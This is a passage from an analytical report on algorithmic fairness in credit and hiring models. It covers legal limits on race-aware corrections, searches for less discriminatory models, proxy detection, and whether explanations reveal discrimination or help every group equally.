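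In *Race-Aware Algorithms*, Kim (2022) expects American courts to look very critically at any method that approves a fixed share of each racial group or adjusts scores by race to get proportional results. Federal law expressly forbids employers from using different cut-offs by race on employment tests.

Special purpose credit programmes, which aim to redress past discrimination, gave lenders one recognised way to favour a disadvantaged group openly. Volkova (2026) reports in *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance* that seven federal agencies withdrew 2022 guidance encouraging these programmes in August 2026. According to Place (2026) in *Banks ended aid to minority borrowers before official ban*, the new guidance forbids them, and some banks had already closed theirs.

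### Group data in training only

Engineers have tried to avoid openly group-based decisions by using applicants' groups only to train the model. The training program uses each past applicant's group to adjust the weights of the model's inputs until the gap between groups is small. The finished model is not given an applicant's group, so two new applicants who differ only in group get the same score.

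The finished model can favour group B only through inputs that help reveal who belongs to it. Lipton and colleagues showed the consequences with 2,000 simulated job applicants. The men averaged 11 years of experience and the women 5, and employers had hired on experience alone, so they had hired far more men. The data also included hair length, which had played no part in hiring, but women had longer hair on average.

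The researchers then applied a published method for equalising hiring rates. It more or less succeeded by rewarding long hair. Several women with more than 12 years of experience missed out on jobs they would have got under the old rule, because their hair was short. Several long-haired men got jobs that their experience alone would not have earned them.

The same thing happened when Lipton and colleagues used about 9,000 real applications to a computer science master's programme at a large American university. The university had admitted men and women at nearly equal rates, so the researchers created a bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. They then trained a model on these records and applied the correction, which changed 43 applicants in the test data from admitted to rejected. Five of them were women whose other details, such as their country and interests,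 led the model to treat them like men.

The correction raised women's admission rate to 77.6% of men's and could not raise it further. Separate cut-offs for men and women reached 78.3% at the same accuracy, and about 100% with a further loss of less than one percentage point of accuracy. In another test, on 30,000 credit-card records, the training method made the model less accurate and its results slightly less equal. That failure probably reflects the particular method, which relies on approximations, but the proof that separate cut-offs do at least as well covers every method of this kind.

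*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) argues that such a model would favour applicants in branches of computer science that more women have chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over those in male-dominated branches such as machine learning. A woman who entered machine learning would be at a disadvantage, and the correction might discourage other women from following her.

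The lender's program might give 15 extra points to applicants with prepaid phones because these phones are more common in group B, although the type of phone contract has no bearing on repayment. The lender could then truthfully tell an applicant that she was refused because she has a monthly phone contract. That reason would be faithful to the model and would not mention her group, but it would make no sense as a reason about credit. To explain it, the lender would have to disclose how it trained the model and admit that the phone counts because it helps to identify group B. A lawyer could use that disclosure to argue direct discrimination.

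If a model's inputs together reveal group membership perfectly, the model can reproduce separate cut-offs for each group without receiving group membership as an input. Lipton and colleagues think such a model deserves at least as much legal suspicion as one that uses group membership openly. They also warn that the method gives firms a reason to collect inputs that reveal group membership and predict nothing else.

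Kim considers the legal status of training-only corrections uncertain. A designer who used racial data to find close proxies and then excluded a disfavoured group would clearly break the law, even if the finished model never received anyone's race. When the aim is to remove a disadvantage, legality depends largely on whether the designer has a substantive reason for each change. One hiring model favoured applicants named Jared who had played lacrosse at school, and an employer could drop such inputs as irrelevant. A program that keeps adjusting a model until the results are proportional is more vulnerable to legal challenge. A lender with a substantive reason for each change could also give the applicant a sensible explanation.

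### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

The remaining option is to train many models without group membership as an input, measure the gap between groups that each one produces, and choose the one with the smallest gap among those that predict well enough. This can work because equally accurate models can make different mistakes. Two models might each be wrong about one loan applicant in ten, but about different applicants, so the choice between them can affect how many people in each group get a loan.

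American law has long considered less discriminatory alternatives in claims of indirect discrimination. If the claimant shows that a practice harms one group more, the firm must show a business need for it. The claimant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that meets the same need. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that the firm should have to search for alternatives, since it tries out many models anyway. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) points out that an outsider usually needs the trained model or a large part of its training data to find an alternative. A firm's secrecy can therefore defeat the claim.

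The case of Upstart, an American company that uses machine learning to assess borrowers, suggests that finding a less discriminatory model is hard even with the company's cooperation. As Black, Koepke and colleagues recount, Upstart let an independent monitor examine its model, and the monitor found significantly lower approval rates for Black applicants than for white ones. The monitor then tried every combination of the model's inputs and varied its training settings. It counted an alternative as equivalent if its performance was within the margin of uncertainty around the original's. Several models with smaller gaps met this test, but Upstart said the monitor's approach would make its models unacceptably inaccurate and declined to adopt it. The process took most of two years, and Upstart replaced its model before the monitor could recommend an alternative.

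Nobody has settled how much accuracy a lender must give up. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) lists three tolerances that recur in practice. An alternative model may qualify if it is within one or two percentage points of the current model's accuracy, falls within that model's margin of error, or at least outperforms the firm's previous model.

Past data alone cannot show that a less discriminatory alternative exists. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, describe a rule that approves only those who repaid in the old data but everyone in the new data. The rule is perfectly accurate on the old data and leaves no gap in approval rates between groups in the new data, yet no lender could use it. The paper therefore counts an algorithm as a less discriminatory alternative only if people can reasonably expect it to be at least as accurate on future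 applicants, with a significantly smaller gap.

### How small the gap can get

Lenders sometimes argue that an accurate model must have a gap if the groups repay at different rates. Laufer and colleagues calculated when that is true. They measure the usefulness of a lending rule as

U = share of good payers approved − λ × share of defaulters approved

where λ is the weight the lender puts on avoiding defaulters. If group A repays more often, a rule with no gap and at least the same usefulness exists whenever the current rule's U is no higher than

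U* = 1 − min( n_A ÷ n_good, λ × n_B ÷ n_bad ) × (r_A − r_B)

Here n_A and n_B are the sizes of the groups, n_good and n_bad are the numbers of good payers and defaulters, and r_A and r_B are the repayment rates. The formula assumes a perfect model whose gap in approval rates is closed either by refusing good payers in group A or by approving defaulters in group B, whichever reduces its performance less.

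Suppose again that 80% of group A and 70% of group B would repay, which makes 480 and 280 good payers, and set λ at 1. The option that lowers U less is to refuse 60 good payers in group A, so U* is 1 − 60/760, or 0.92. Our lender approves 528 people. Even if all of them repaid, they would be only 528 of the 760 good payers, for a U of 0.69. Arithmetic alone therefore does not explain why the lender falls short of 0.92. But the rule in the proof requires knowing in advance who will repay, so the lender still has to find a usable model.

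Finding the smallest possible gap is also computationally hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. Laufer and colleagues show that this difficulty is a weak excuse, because a firm that knows how likely each kind of applicant is to repay can efficiently get as close to the minimum as it likes.

To see what an ordinary search achieves, researchers trained 10,000 versions of several models, each on a different random sample of the training data. They drew 100 versions, picked the one with the smallest gap on one set of people, and tested that version on another set. They repeated this 2,000 times. The table gives the results for men and women in the Adult income data. Changes are in points, on a scale where a perfect model has a usefulness of 100.

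| Model | Change in gap | Change in usefulness | How often the pick had the smallest gap on new people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | −4.5 | −1.1 (not significant) | 73% |
| Logistic regression, a weighted sum of inputs | −1.7 | −1.9 | 64% |
| Random forest | −1.0 | +1.2 | 37% |

The random forest became both fairer and more useful, so the two aims need not conflict. But the improvements are small. Our lender has to cut its gap by 6 points, from 18 to 12, and none of these searches cut the gap by that much. On the German credit data, a much smaller set where the gap was tiny to begin with, the search made no significant difference.

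Retraining the same kind of model soon does little more to reduce the gap between groups. In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) propose that a firm continue only while the expected reduction in the gap is worth the cost of training another model. Their method puts a statistical upper limit on that expected reduction, which the firm could show to a court. In credit and housing data, the gains had shrunk to hundredths of a percent per model after about 60 models, and in several cases after fewer than 10. The limit applies only to the kind of retraining the firm tried, so different inputs or better data might still help.

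A firm can also change what the model predicts. Kim describes a health-care program that offered extra help to patients with high predicted medical costs. Black patients tend to receive less care than equally ill white patients, which lowers their costs, so they had to be sicker to qualify. Researchers found that predicting chronic conditions instead was similarly accurate and greatly reduced the disparity. Kim considers this kind of correction clearly lawful. It is also easy to explain, because illness is a better reason than cost for offering medical help.

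### Is the search itself direct discrimination?

Every model the lender could pick scores both groups by the same rule. A faithful explanation of a refusal would name the inputs that counted against the applicant, and her group would not be among them. The sensitive information is in the record of the search, which would show that the lender preferred this model because it approved more people in group B. Some of the people refused in group A would have got a loan under a model the lender rejected, and they could argue that they lost out because of their group.

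Black, Koepke and colleagues reply that a developer who compares the overall results of several models does not decide any individual application by race. They distinguish this from the practice the Supreme Court struck down in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), which allowed a university to let race tip the decision on a particular applicant. That case also rested on a constitutional clause that does not apply directly to private companies, whereas civil rights statutes already require those companies to avoid unnecessary disparities.

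Kim adds that the refused applicant had no prior right to the model the lender rejected. The applicant's complaint assumes that the lender distorted a correct model to help group B. If several models predict equally well, she cannot treat any one of them as the baseline for measuring a loss.

Other scholars see more danger. In *Affirmative Algorithms*, Ho and Xiang (2020) warn that courts will probably treat fairness corrections as "algorithmic affirmative action", which carries serious legal risks. In *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?*, Bent (2020) finds no clear answer in the law on whether an employer may include race in a model to offset the harm the model would otherwise do to minorities. Kim objects that both papers assume any use of race needs special justification, although correction methods differ widely.

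The case for the search is strongest when a lender chooses among models it would have built anyway. The case weakens as the search becomes automatic, because a program that revises a model thousands of times until the gap disappears is hard to distinguish from one that trains on group data. Kim found no case law on this exact question.

Keeping an honest record carries a second risk. Black, Koepke and colleagues suggest that if a firm found a fairer model and rejected it, that might be evidence against the firm. But 63% of the time in the Adult experiment, the random forest that looked best during the search turned out not to have the smallest gap. Even a careful lender will therefore reject some models that later prove fairer, and Laufer and colleagues advise against punishing firms merely for that. A lender that expected punishment would have a reason to test fewer models or keep worse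 records.

### When chance decides

Some corrections make decisions partly at random. If 48 applicants in group B were tied at 610 and the lender needed only 24 more approvals, it could draw lots among them. Laufer and colleagues allow random decisions in their calculations because these can produce combinations of usefulness and equality that a fixed rule cannot. They also cite Pleiss and colleagues' finding that satisfying certain fairness requirements on error rates is equivalent to treating some people randomly.

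The lender would struggle to give the 24 applicants who lost the draw a reason. It could truthfully name the debts that kept an applicant below 620, but 24 people with the same score got a loan. Losing the draw would give her nothing to correct or learn from before applying again. She could check whether the draw was fair, but only if the lender disclosed the odds and kept a record. Holding the lottery only for group B would also be direct discrimination, like a lower cut-off. Opening it to everyone would avoid that problem but would raise group A's approval rate too.

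Chance plays a less visible role when a lender searches many models. Two equally accurate models may produce different decisions for the same applicant because they were trained on different random samples. If the lender adopts the one that rejects her, it can describe that model accurately in its notice without disclosing that an equally accurate one would have approved her.

### How American lenders correct their models

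For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors from dozens of organisations about how financial institutions test for and reduce discrimination. The sample includes nobody from smaller institutions or state regulators, and participants may have described their work favourably. The interviews took place before the CFPB removed indirect discrimination from its credit rules. Two organisations are challenging the bureau's rule changes in court, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

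Every participant from a regulated institution described a team responsible for fair lending. Firms usually begin by rating a model's risk, which is higher the more directly the model affects customers. They check the model's inputs for protected characteristics and close proxies, and some firms sort the inputs into green, yellow and red lists. Firms also test the outcomes of the riskiest models, typically using race estimated from names and addresses.

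When a test finds a gap, most firms remove one input at a time, retrain the model and see whether the gap narrows. For a model with 20 inputs, this "drop-one" method tries only 20 of the more than one million possible combinations of inputs. It also works poorly when several inputs carry the same information, because removing one leaves that information in the others. Several participants said the method no longer worked for complex models.

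A few firms build thousands of candidate models with different designs and choose the fairest of those that perform within 1–2% of the original. One engineer's legal department approved such a search because the search used group data only to evaluate models after training. Another engineer had used generative adversarial networks, in which two neural networks train against each other, and found them far more effective than dropping inputs.

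The main legal reason for caution is the ban on direct discrimination, which many firms read as forbidding any use of protected characteristics in building a model, even to reduce a disparity. Black, Bogen and colleagues disagree with that reading but found that it shapes daily work. Participants also said that keeping to drop-one felt safer because regulators had tolerated the older methods and never fully endorsed the newer ones.

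Many firms therefore separate the people who build models from the people who test them. The builders cannot see group data, and at some firms they cannot see the test results either. One engineer said that after a bad result, the builders would learn only that they had to change the model, not what was wrong with it. Builders who work this way would struggle to explain why the model weighs its inputs as it does.

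One institution lets its model builders use an automatic bias estimator, which reports disparities without revealing anyone's race, but limits the number of runs. A lawyer there worried that someone could run 150 versions of a model through the tool and indirectly obtain the demographic information. The worry is reasonable, since builders can learn something from each result about which inputs are linked to race. But the cap also limits how many fairer models they can find.

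Engineers complained that separating the team that builds a model from the team that tests it led to long exchanges as they tried to fix the model without seeing the analysis. One participant said the separation required two complete modelling teams, and another said it was part of why they left a job. Some firms have begun to let the building team run the tests itself after it has finished its best-performing model.

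Even when testers find a better alternative, business executives decide whether to use it. Participants described colleagues who rejected a fairer model over a very small loss of performance. Two participants found this inconsistent, and one asked why a firm that lets a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% before retraining could not accept a similar loss to reduce discrimination. Several wanted regulators to set a numerical standard. Others had used the lack of one to try better methods, while some firms had used it to do as little as possible. One lawyer's firm often skipped the statistical tests for models built on ordinary credit data because it was confident it could justify those models.

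Participants said that firms did this work far more because of examinations by regulators than because of lawsuits. To prepare for an examination, a firm that wants to launch a model with a known disparity often writes a memo describing the model's inputs, its performance, the test results, any fairer alternatives and why the firm rejected them. An applicant who suspected discrimination could learn a lot from this memo, but the examinations are confidential.

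## Can explanations show whether a model discriminates?

An explanation can expose discrimination by showing that a model relied on a protected characteristic or an obvious proxy. If a lending model's explanation for a refusal mentions only debts and missed payments, that is much weaker evidence that the model is fair. The model may still be picking up group membership from many inputs that each reveal a little about it, and even a perfect explanation of one refusal doesn't show whether approval rates differ between groups.

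### What an explanation can reveal

The invented lender's approval rates of 60% and 42% show a gap but not its cause. An auditor with access to the model could take a refused applicant from group B, change only her postcode, and run the model again. If the model then approved her, the auditor would know that her postcode had affected the decision, which approval rates alone cannot show. Such evidence could support a claim of direct discrimination even if the groups' approval rates were equal.

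*Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (2023), a review of research on explanations, describes a case in which researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which young offenders would reoffend. They then applied LIME, a popular feature attribution method, and found that the models relied largely on static variables (facts that do not change) when the data included them. According to the review, LIME revealed bias in all of the models, which allowed the researchers to try corrections.

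Explanations are also useful because people can recognise an absurd reason. An employer that learned its hiring model scored applicants higher for being named Jared would know something was wrong without comparing hiring rates.

Finding that a model uses a protected characteristic does not establish whether it harms the group. Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, give the example of university admission tests. Some students can afford coaching and retakes, so the same score may predict different college results for different groups. A model that knows an applicant's group can adjust for this. An explanation would show that the model used group membership, but an auditor would still have to find out whom this helped. In lending, using a protected characteristic could be unlawful whether it helped or harmed the group.

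### Why an innocent explanation proves little

Suppose the lender, whose cut-off is 620, compares a refused applicant from group B who scored 612 with an approved applicant who scored 630.

| Input | Points lost against the approved applicant |
|---|---|
| Debts | 5 |
| Time in current job | 3 |
| Ten minor inputs, one point each | 10 |
| Total | 18 |

The lender's notice lists the two largest reasons for refusing the applicant, her debts and her short time in the job, and both are true. But the model also used ten minor inputs, such as her type of phone contract, her email provider and the hour at which she applied. Without them, she would have scored 622 and got the loan.

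If a typical member of group B loses eight of those ten points and a typical member of group A loses two, the minor inputs put group B six points behind. Hardly any refusal notice would mention these inputs, because each one is too small to rank among the main reasons. An auditor could see the effect by adding them together, but only if she already knew which inputs were linked to group membership. Deck and colleagues warn that many popular explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, do not account for such links.

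Explaining decisions one applicant at a time also hides the overall pattern. The lender refused 240 people in group A and 232 in group B. Someone who read all 472 refusal notices and knew each recipient's group might conclude that the lender treated the groups much the same. The gap in refusal rates appears only after counting the approved applicants too, and they receive no refusal notice.

Checking explanations for protected characteristics can even make the lending rule with the more unequal outcomes look like the fairer one. The lender's single cut-off ignores group membership but produces an adverse impact ratio of 0.70, while a lower cut-off for group B uses group membership and raises the ratio to 0.80. An auditor who relied on explanations would object only to the second rule, even though its gap is smaller. She would be right about direct discrimination but would have learned nothing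 about indirect discrimination.

Deck and colleagues argue that a low weight on a protected characteristic is neither necessary nor sufficient for equal approval rates, although some researchers have treated it as a guarantee. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) adds that post-hoc methods cannot reliably certify a model's fairness with only black-box access, which allows users to submit inputs and see outputs but not inspect the model's internals.

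### What 175 articles claim

Deck and colleagues searched the literature in September 2022 to find out what researchers expect of explanations. They found 1,003 records and narrowed these to 122 relevant articles published since 2016, then followed citations, which brought the total to 175. They sorted the claims in these articles into seven types and listed which articles supported or criticised each type. An article can be listed under several types, and as both supporting and criticising the same one.

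| Claim about explanations | Articles in support | Articles critical |
|---|---|---|
| They help achieve fairness, in no specified sense | 17 | 2 |
| They let people report whether a model meets a formal measure of fairness | 61 | 10 |
| They let people find the sources of unfairness | 44 | 2 |
| They let people reduce unfairness | 39 | 2 |
| They inform people's judgement of whether a system is fair | 48 | 39 |
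| They make people see a system as fairer | 22 | 7 |
| They let people apply their own ideas of fairness | 21 | 2 |

The claims in the table have broad support, but much of it does not show what people do with explanations. Of the 175 articles, 84 tested methods on data and 76 made conceptual arguments or reviewed other work. Only 29 studied people, although the last three claims are about how people judge, perceive or act.

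In their survey, Deck and colleagues consider many of the claims about explainability and fairness too vague to test. One article they quote describes explainability as the capacity to "reach and guarantee fairness", but a lender can explain every decision perfectly and still use an unfair rule. Deck and colleagues ask researchers to specify which explanation method they mean, which kind of fairness it serves, how it does so and who benefits.

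It also questions the goal of making people see a system as fairer. That is desirable only if the system is fair. Otherwise, the explanation makes the people harmed less likely to complain.

### Searching the inputs for proxies

An auditor can examine the data directly to find which inputs reveal group membership. Firms often do this by measuring how strongly each input correlates with race or sex. But a correlation averages over everyone, so it can miss an input that reveals the group of only a few people.

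Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes a test that looks for the most revealing part of each input. The auditor divides the input into values or ranges, such as individual postcodes or bands of income, and calculates what share of the people in each one belong to the group. The test flags the input as a proxy if the highest share reaches a threshold T:

T = Bπ ÷ (1 − π + Bπ)

Here π is the group's share of all applicants. B is the strength of evidence the auditor requires, meaning how many times as common a value must be among group members as among everyone else. Group B makes up 40% of the lender's applicants, so π is 0.4. If B is 19, Sharma's illustrative value, T is 0.93. The test would then flag postcode if at least 93% of the applicants from some area belonged to group B.

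The formula adjusts for the size of the group. With a fixed threshold of 95%, a value would count as a proxy only if it were 19 times as common among members as among non-members when the group made up half the population, and about 614 times as common when it made up 3%. Proxies for small minorities would almost always go undetected.

In one experiment on artificial data, Sharma concentrated a group in a narrow band of an input. The test measured a share of 86% in that band, well above the group's overall share of 20%, while the correlation between the input and the group was only 0.02. The next experiment used the Adult income data, with B again set at 19. These are some of the values that the test flagged:

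| Group | Share of everyone | Flagged value | Group's share of people with that value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 66.8% | Relationship: husband | 100% |
| Women | 33.2% | Relationship: wife | 99.9% |
| Women | 33.2% | Occupation: private household service | 94.2% |
| Black people | 9.6% | Native country: Haiti | 96.0% |
| Asian people and Pacific Islanders | 3.1% | Native country: Philippines | 94.6% |

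It is obvious that husbands are men, but the results for countries are more useful. Mutual information, a common average measure, ranked "United States" as more informative than "Philippines" about whether someone was Asian or a Pacific Islander, because the data included very many people from the United States and few of them belonged to this group. An auditor who relied on that ranking would look at the wrong value.

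Firms usually remove an input once they identify it as a proxy, which can make the model less accurate. Sharma instead trains a second model to adjust the input, using the applicant's other details. The goal is for the input to reveal less about the protected characteristic while still helping to predict the outcome.

Sharma tried this on 2018 census survey data from California, with a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000. People recorded as "some other race alone" made up 11.7% of the data but about 29% of those without a high-school diploma. The test flagged education as a proxy for this group, but only because Sharma had lowered B to 3. Removing education reduced the model's accuracy from 0.896 to 0.887, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When a neural network made the adjustment, three of the settings kept between 51% and 89% of education's contribution. A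 lender using this method would then have to explain a refusal by citing a level of education the applicant does not have.

A more serious limitation, which Sharma acknowledges, is that the test examines one input at a time. Suppose that having a prepaid phone, using a certain email provider and applying at night are each three times as common in group B as in group A. An applicant with one of these traits has a 67% chance of belonging to group B, far below the 93% threshold. If the traits are unrelated within each group, an applicant with all three has a 95% chance. Each input would pass the test, even though together they reveal the applicant's group. The ten minor inputs in the earlier example could pass this way too.

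An auditor also needs to know, or estimate, who belongs to which group. If she estimates race from surnames and addresses, she cannot properly test whether address is a proxy, because her estimate already depends on it. A flag does not show that the model relies on the input, so she would still need to examine the model. The firm decides how strict the test is by choosing B. Sharma works for Upstart, the lender whose model an independent monitor had examined. Upstart funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods.

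### When equal decisions have different reasons

A lender might approve men and women at equal rates but judge the men mainly on their credit scores and the women on their employment history. Tests of outcomes alone would not detect this difference. Popoola and Sheppard (2025), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, call it "hidden procedural bias" and consider it disparate treatment under US lending law, even if approval rates are equal.

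To look for it, they match each person with someone from the other group who has similar finances and the same recorded outcome, such as good credit. They then calculate a feature attribution for both people, using the same reference. Each attribution is a list of numbers, one for every input. They rescale each list to a length of 1, so that only the proportions matter, and measure how far apart the two are:

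difference in reasons = ½ × distance between the two rescaled lists

A result of 0 means that the inputs counted in the same proportions for both people, and 1 means that they counted in exactly opposite directions.

Popoola and Sheppard applied this to an ordinary neural network, five existing methods for making outcomes fairer, and their own method, which penalises differences in reasons during training. They used three real datasets, including American mortgage records from 2024, and 10,000 artificial cases. The table shows how many people got the same decision as their match but for different reasons.

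| Data | Groups compared | Existing methods | Their method |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | Sex | 68–92% | 17% |
| Adult income | Sex | 67–93% | 1% |
| US mortgages | White and non-white applicants | 50–53% | 1% |
| Artificial data | Two invented groups | 39–99% | 30% |

The existing fairness methods did not reliably reduce these shares and greatly increased them on some data. Popoola and Sheppard conclude that equalising outcomes does not equalise the reasons behind them. The mortgage results need some caution, because the paper gives the average difference under its own method as 0.16 in one place and 0.26 in another.

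The measure itself can also mislead, because matched people are similar but not identical, and a model that applies the same formula to both can still appear to use different reasons. The simple risk score from earlier divides debts as a percentage of income by ten and subtracts half the number of years in the job. Suppose the reference is someone with debts of 30% and four years in the job. A man with debts of 35% and the same time in the job scores half a point higher than the reference, entirely because of his debts. A woman with debts of 30% and three years in the job also scores half a point higher, but entirely because of her shorter time in the job.

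The two have nearly the same finances, the same score and the same formula, yet the difference in reasons is 0.71, higher than the average for any model in the study. Popoola and Sheppard acknowledge that imperfect matches leave some difference even when a model treats the groups identically, but they expect close matching to limit it. Here the match is close and the difference is still large, so their percentages do not show what share of people a model judged by a different standard because of their group.

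They also trained a model on the German data to be accurate and to give consistent reasons. The gap in error rates fell to zero, although they had not asked for equal outcomes. They suggest that consistent reasoning naturally promotes equal outcomes, but the model may have simply approved everybody, which would also leave no gap between the groups. Its F1 score, which combines the share of good payers it approves with the share of its approvals that are good payers, was 0.8235. Approving everybody in this dataset, where 70% of people are good credit risks, would give exactly that score.

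### What people do when they see an explanation

Loan officers and recruiters often make the final decision after seeing a model's recommendation. If an explanation showed them that the recommendation was biased, they could overrule it. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) tested whether people do this well.

Researchers recruited 600 people online and asked each of them to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each described a professor or a teacher. Participants earned a small bonus for every correct answer. An AI system recommended an answer for each biography and was right about eight and wrong about six. All six mistakes followed gender stereotypes. The system classified three women professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

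The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. Some saw only the recommendation. Others also saw highlighted words related to the job, such as "faculty" or "kindergarten". The rest saw highlighted words linked to gender, including pronouns, "husband" and "wife", and less obvious ones such as "dance" and "engineering". The highlights came from two real models that used different words but made the same recommendations for all 14 biographies. Any difference between the groups therefore came from the explanations.

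| | No explanation | Job-related words | Gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| How fair the system seemed, from 1 to 5 | Not asked | 3.53 | 2.54 |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. The participants would have scored 57% by accepting every recommendation from the system, and they did hardly any better than that.

People who saw gendered words found the system less fair. According to Gallaga's University of Texas article about the study, *When Should Humans Override AI?*, they were also 4.5 percentage points more likely to override a recommendation than people who saw job-related words. But they were no better at picking out wrong recommendations. When the system called a woman a teacher, for example, they became more likely to change the answer to professor, whether or not she was a professor.

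Perceived fairness followed the same pattern. Participants who considered the system least fair overrode 52% of its recommendations, compared with 31% among those who considered it most fair, but the balance between helpful and harmful overrides did not change. Participants were acting on a general suspicion that did not help them identify mistaken recommendations.

Gendered highlights nevertheless made the results more equal. Without explanations, participants mistook 41.3% of the women professors for teachers, but only 21.9% of the men. Gendered highlights cut this gap from about 19 points to 9.7, because participants made fewer such mistakes about women and more about men. Job-related highlights widened the gap. They made the system look fairer, and participants followed more of its stereotyped recommendations, although the other participants saw the same ones.

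So the participants were mostly overriding more recommendations rather than correcting unfair ones. That narrowed the gap because every mistake in the experiment followed a stereotype. If a system had overcorrected for stereotypes, the same suspicion could have widened the gap. The participants were also laypeople, and the researchers had left out biographies that were too easy to classify. An experienced recruiter might do better, but would need to know which recommendations were likely to be wrong, and highlighted words do not show that.

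Other experiments show that people's sense of fairness is a poor guide to whether a system discriminates. Deck and colleagues cite one in which perceived fairness depended mainly on whether the outcome was favourable, and another in which explanations increased trust and perceived fairness even though the scenario suggested the system was unfair.

Explanations that address fairness directly may help a little more. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports an experiment on parole decisions in which people received AI advice and explanations built around a chosen fairness criterion. The explanations slightly improved their decisions but had no significant effect on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice uncritically. The study suggests that participants may have moved towards the values built into the explanations, in which case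 whoever chooses the criterion also influences the decisions.

### When the explainer has something to lose

A developer looking for faults in her own model wants the most informative explanation she can get, but a lender answering a complaint wants to satisfy the applicant or the regulator without giving them grounds to challenge the decision. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that post-hoc explanations can work in the developer's situation but are unsuitable for the lender's.

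Bordt and colleagues start from the claim that a complex model generally has no single true reason for a decision, and that different reasonable explanation methods give different answers. They applied four methods to the same model's prediction for one person in the Adult income data. One method attributed a large share of the prediction to the first of the model's 12 inputs, while another attributed the largest share to the ninth.

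Because the lender chooses the explanation method, it can select a convenient explanation without saying anything false. Researchers have also shown that a firm can deliberately make a discriminatory model's explanations hide the discrimination.

An applicant has little chance of noticing an untruthful explanation. Deck and colleagues cite a proof that someone who receives a single explanation from a remote system cannot tell whether it is true. They also describe an experiment showing that providers have an incentive to choose the explanation least likely to reveal unfairness, because it attracts fewer complaints. People normally learn whom to trust by repeatedly checking what they are told, but Bordt and colleagues point out that a refused applicant may deal with a lender only once, so the lender risks little by misleading her.

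They see limited value in testing the explanations themselves, because an examiner could at best check that an explanation is consistent with the decision, and would usually learn more by testing the model's decisions directly. They conclude that a society unwilling to give firms this much discretion should forbid black-box models for such decisions and require interpretable or otherwise restricted ones.

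The argument does not require so strong a conclusion. Regulators could reduce the lender's freedom by prescribing the method and the comparison in advance and punishing firms that depart from them. The content of the explanation also matters, because a lender has no incentive to invent a reason that damages its own case. If it tells an applicant that her postcode counted heavily against her, she has good evidence, but she still doesn't know whether it discriminated if it tells her that her debts were too high.

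### Testing outcomes from outside

Global Witness's investigation of Facebook job adverts shows how much an outsider can find out without any explanation. The group paid Facebook to show adverts for different jobs, without asking it to favour either sex, and then checked Facebook's figures on who had seen them. It found that Facebook was showing adverts for mechanics' jobs in France almost entirely to men.

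In 2025 two national equality bodies, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights and France's Defender of Rights, found that Facebook's delivery of job adverts discriminated by sex. Meta may well be right that its system only follows people's interests, but predicting interest from past behaviour can keep women from seeing jobs that few women have held.

The test measured who saw the adverts, so it could not show why. The system might have learned from who had clicked on similar adverts, or responded to the wording or the picture. It might also have shown an advert to fewer women because other advertisers were paying more to reach them. Each cause would need a different remedy, and Meta would have to examine its own system to find the right one. The test also cannot show whether a particular woman would otherwise have seen the mechanic's job, or whether fewer women applied for it as a result.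 Results for a few adverts are weak evidence about other occupations.

Outsiders could run this test because Facebook sells adverts to almost anyone and reports the sex of the audience. Lenders are much harder to test. Agan and Starr could send employers thousands of applications from fictitious people, but a lender checks each applicant against a real credit file and normally tells people only about their own applications. An investigator would need the lender's records, or a regulator with the power to demand them, to discover the invented lender's gap in approval rates.

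## Do explanations help every group equally?

A lender that chooses its explanation method honestly and explains every refusal may still serve group B worse than group A. Its explanations may describe the model less accurately for group B. It may make fewer decisions about group B that a person can follow. Or its advice may be accurate and clear for everybody, but take people in group B four times as long to carry out.

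### When an explanation fits one group better

Some methods explain a complex model by fitting a simple one to its decisions. The fitting maximizes overall agreement between the two models, so if the lender uses such a method, the simple model can match decisions about the larger group closely and those about the smaller group only loosely.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
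| Simple model agrees with the real one | 570 | 320 | 890 |
| Faithfulness | 95% | 80% | 89% |

If the lender advertised the overall figure of 89%, it would be overstating how well its explanations work for group B. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, define two measures of the problem:

gap between groups = average difference in faithfulness over all pairs of groups

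shortfall of the worst-served group = overall faithfulness − lowest faithfulness of any group

Here the gap is 15 points and the shortfall is 9.

Unequal faithfulness can also mislead an auditor who studies the simple model in place of the real one. Suppose the simple model wrongly approves 15 people in group A and wrongly refuses 15, which leaves the approval rate at 60%. In group B it wrongly approves 60 and wrongly refuses 20, which raises the rate from 42% to 52%. The auditor would see a gap of 8 points instead of 18. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the distortion always equals the difference between the groups' average errors:

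apparent gap − real gap = average error in A − average error in B

A wrong approval counts as +1 and a wrong refusal as −1. The averages here are 0 and 0.10, so the gap looks 10 points smaller than it is.

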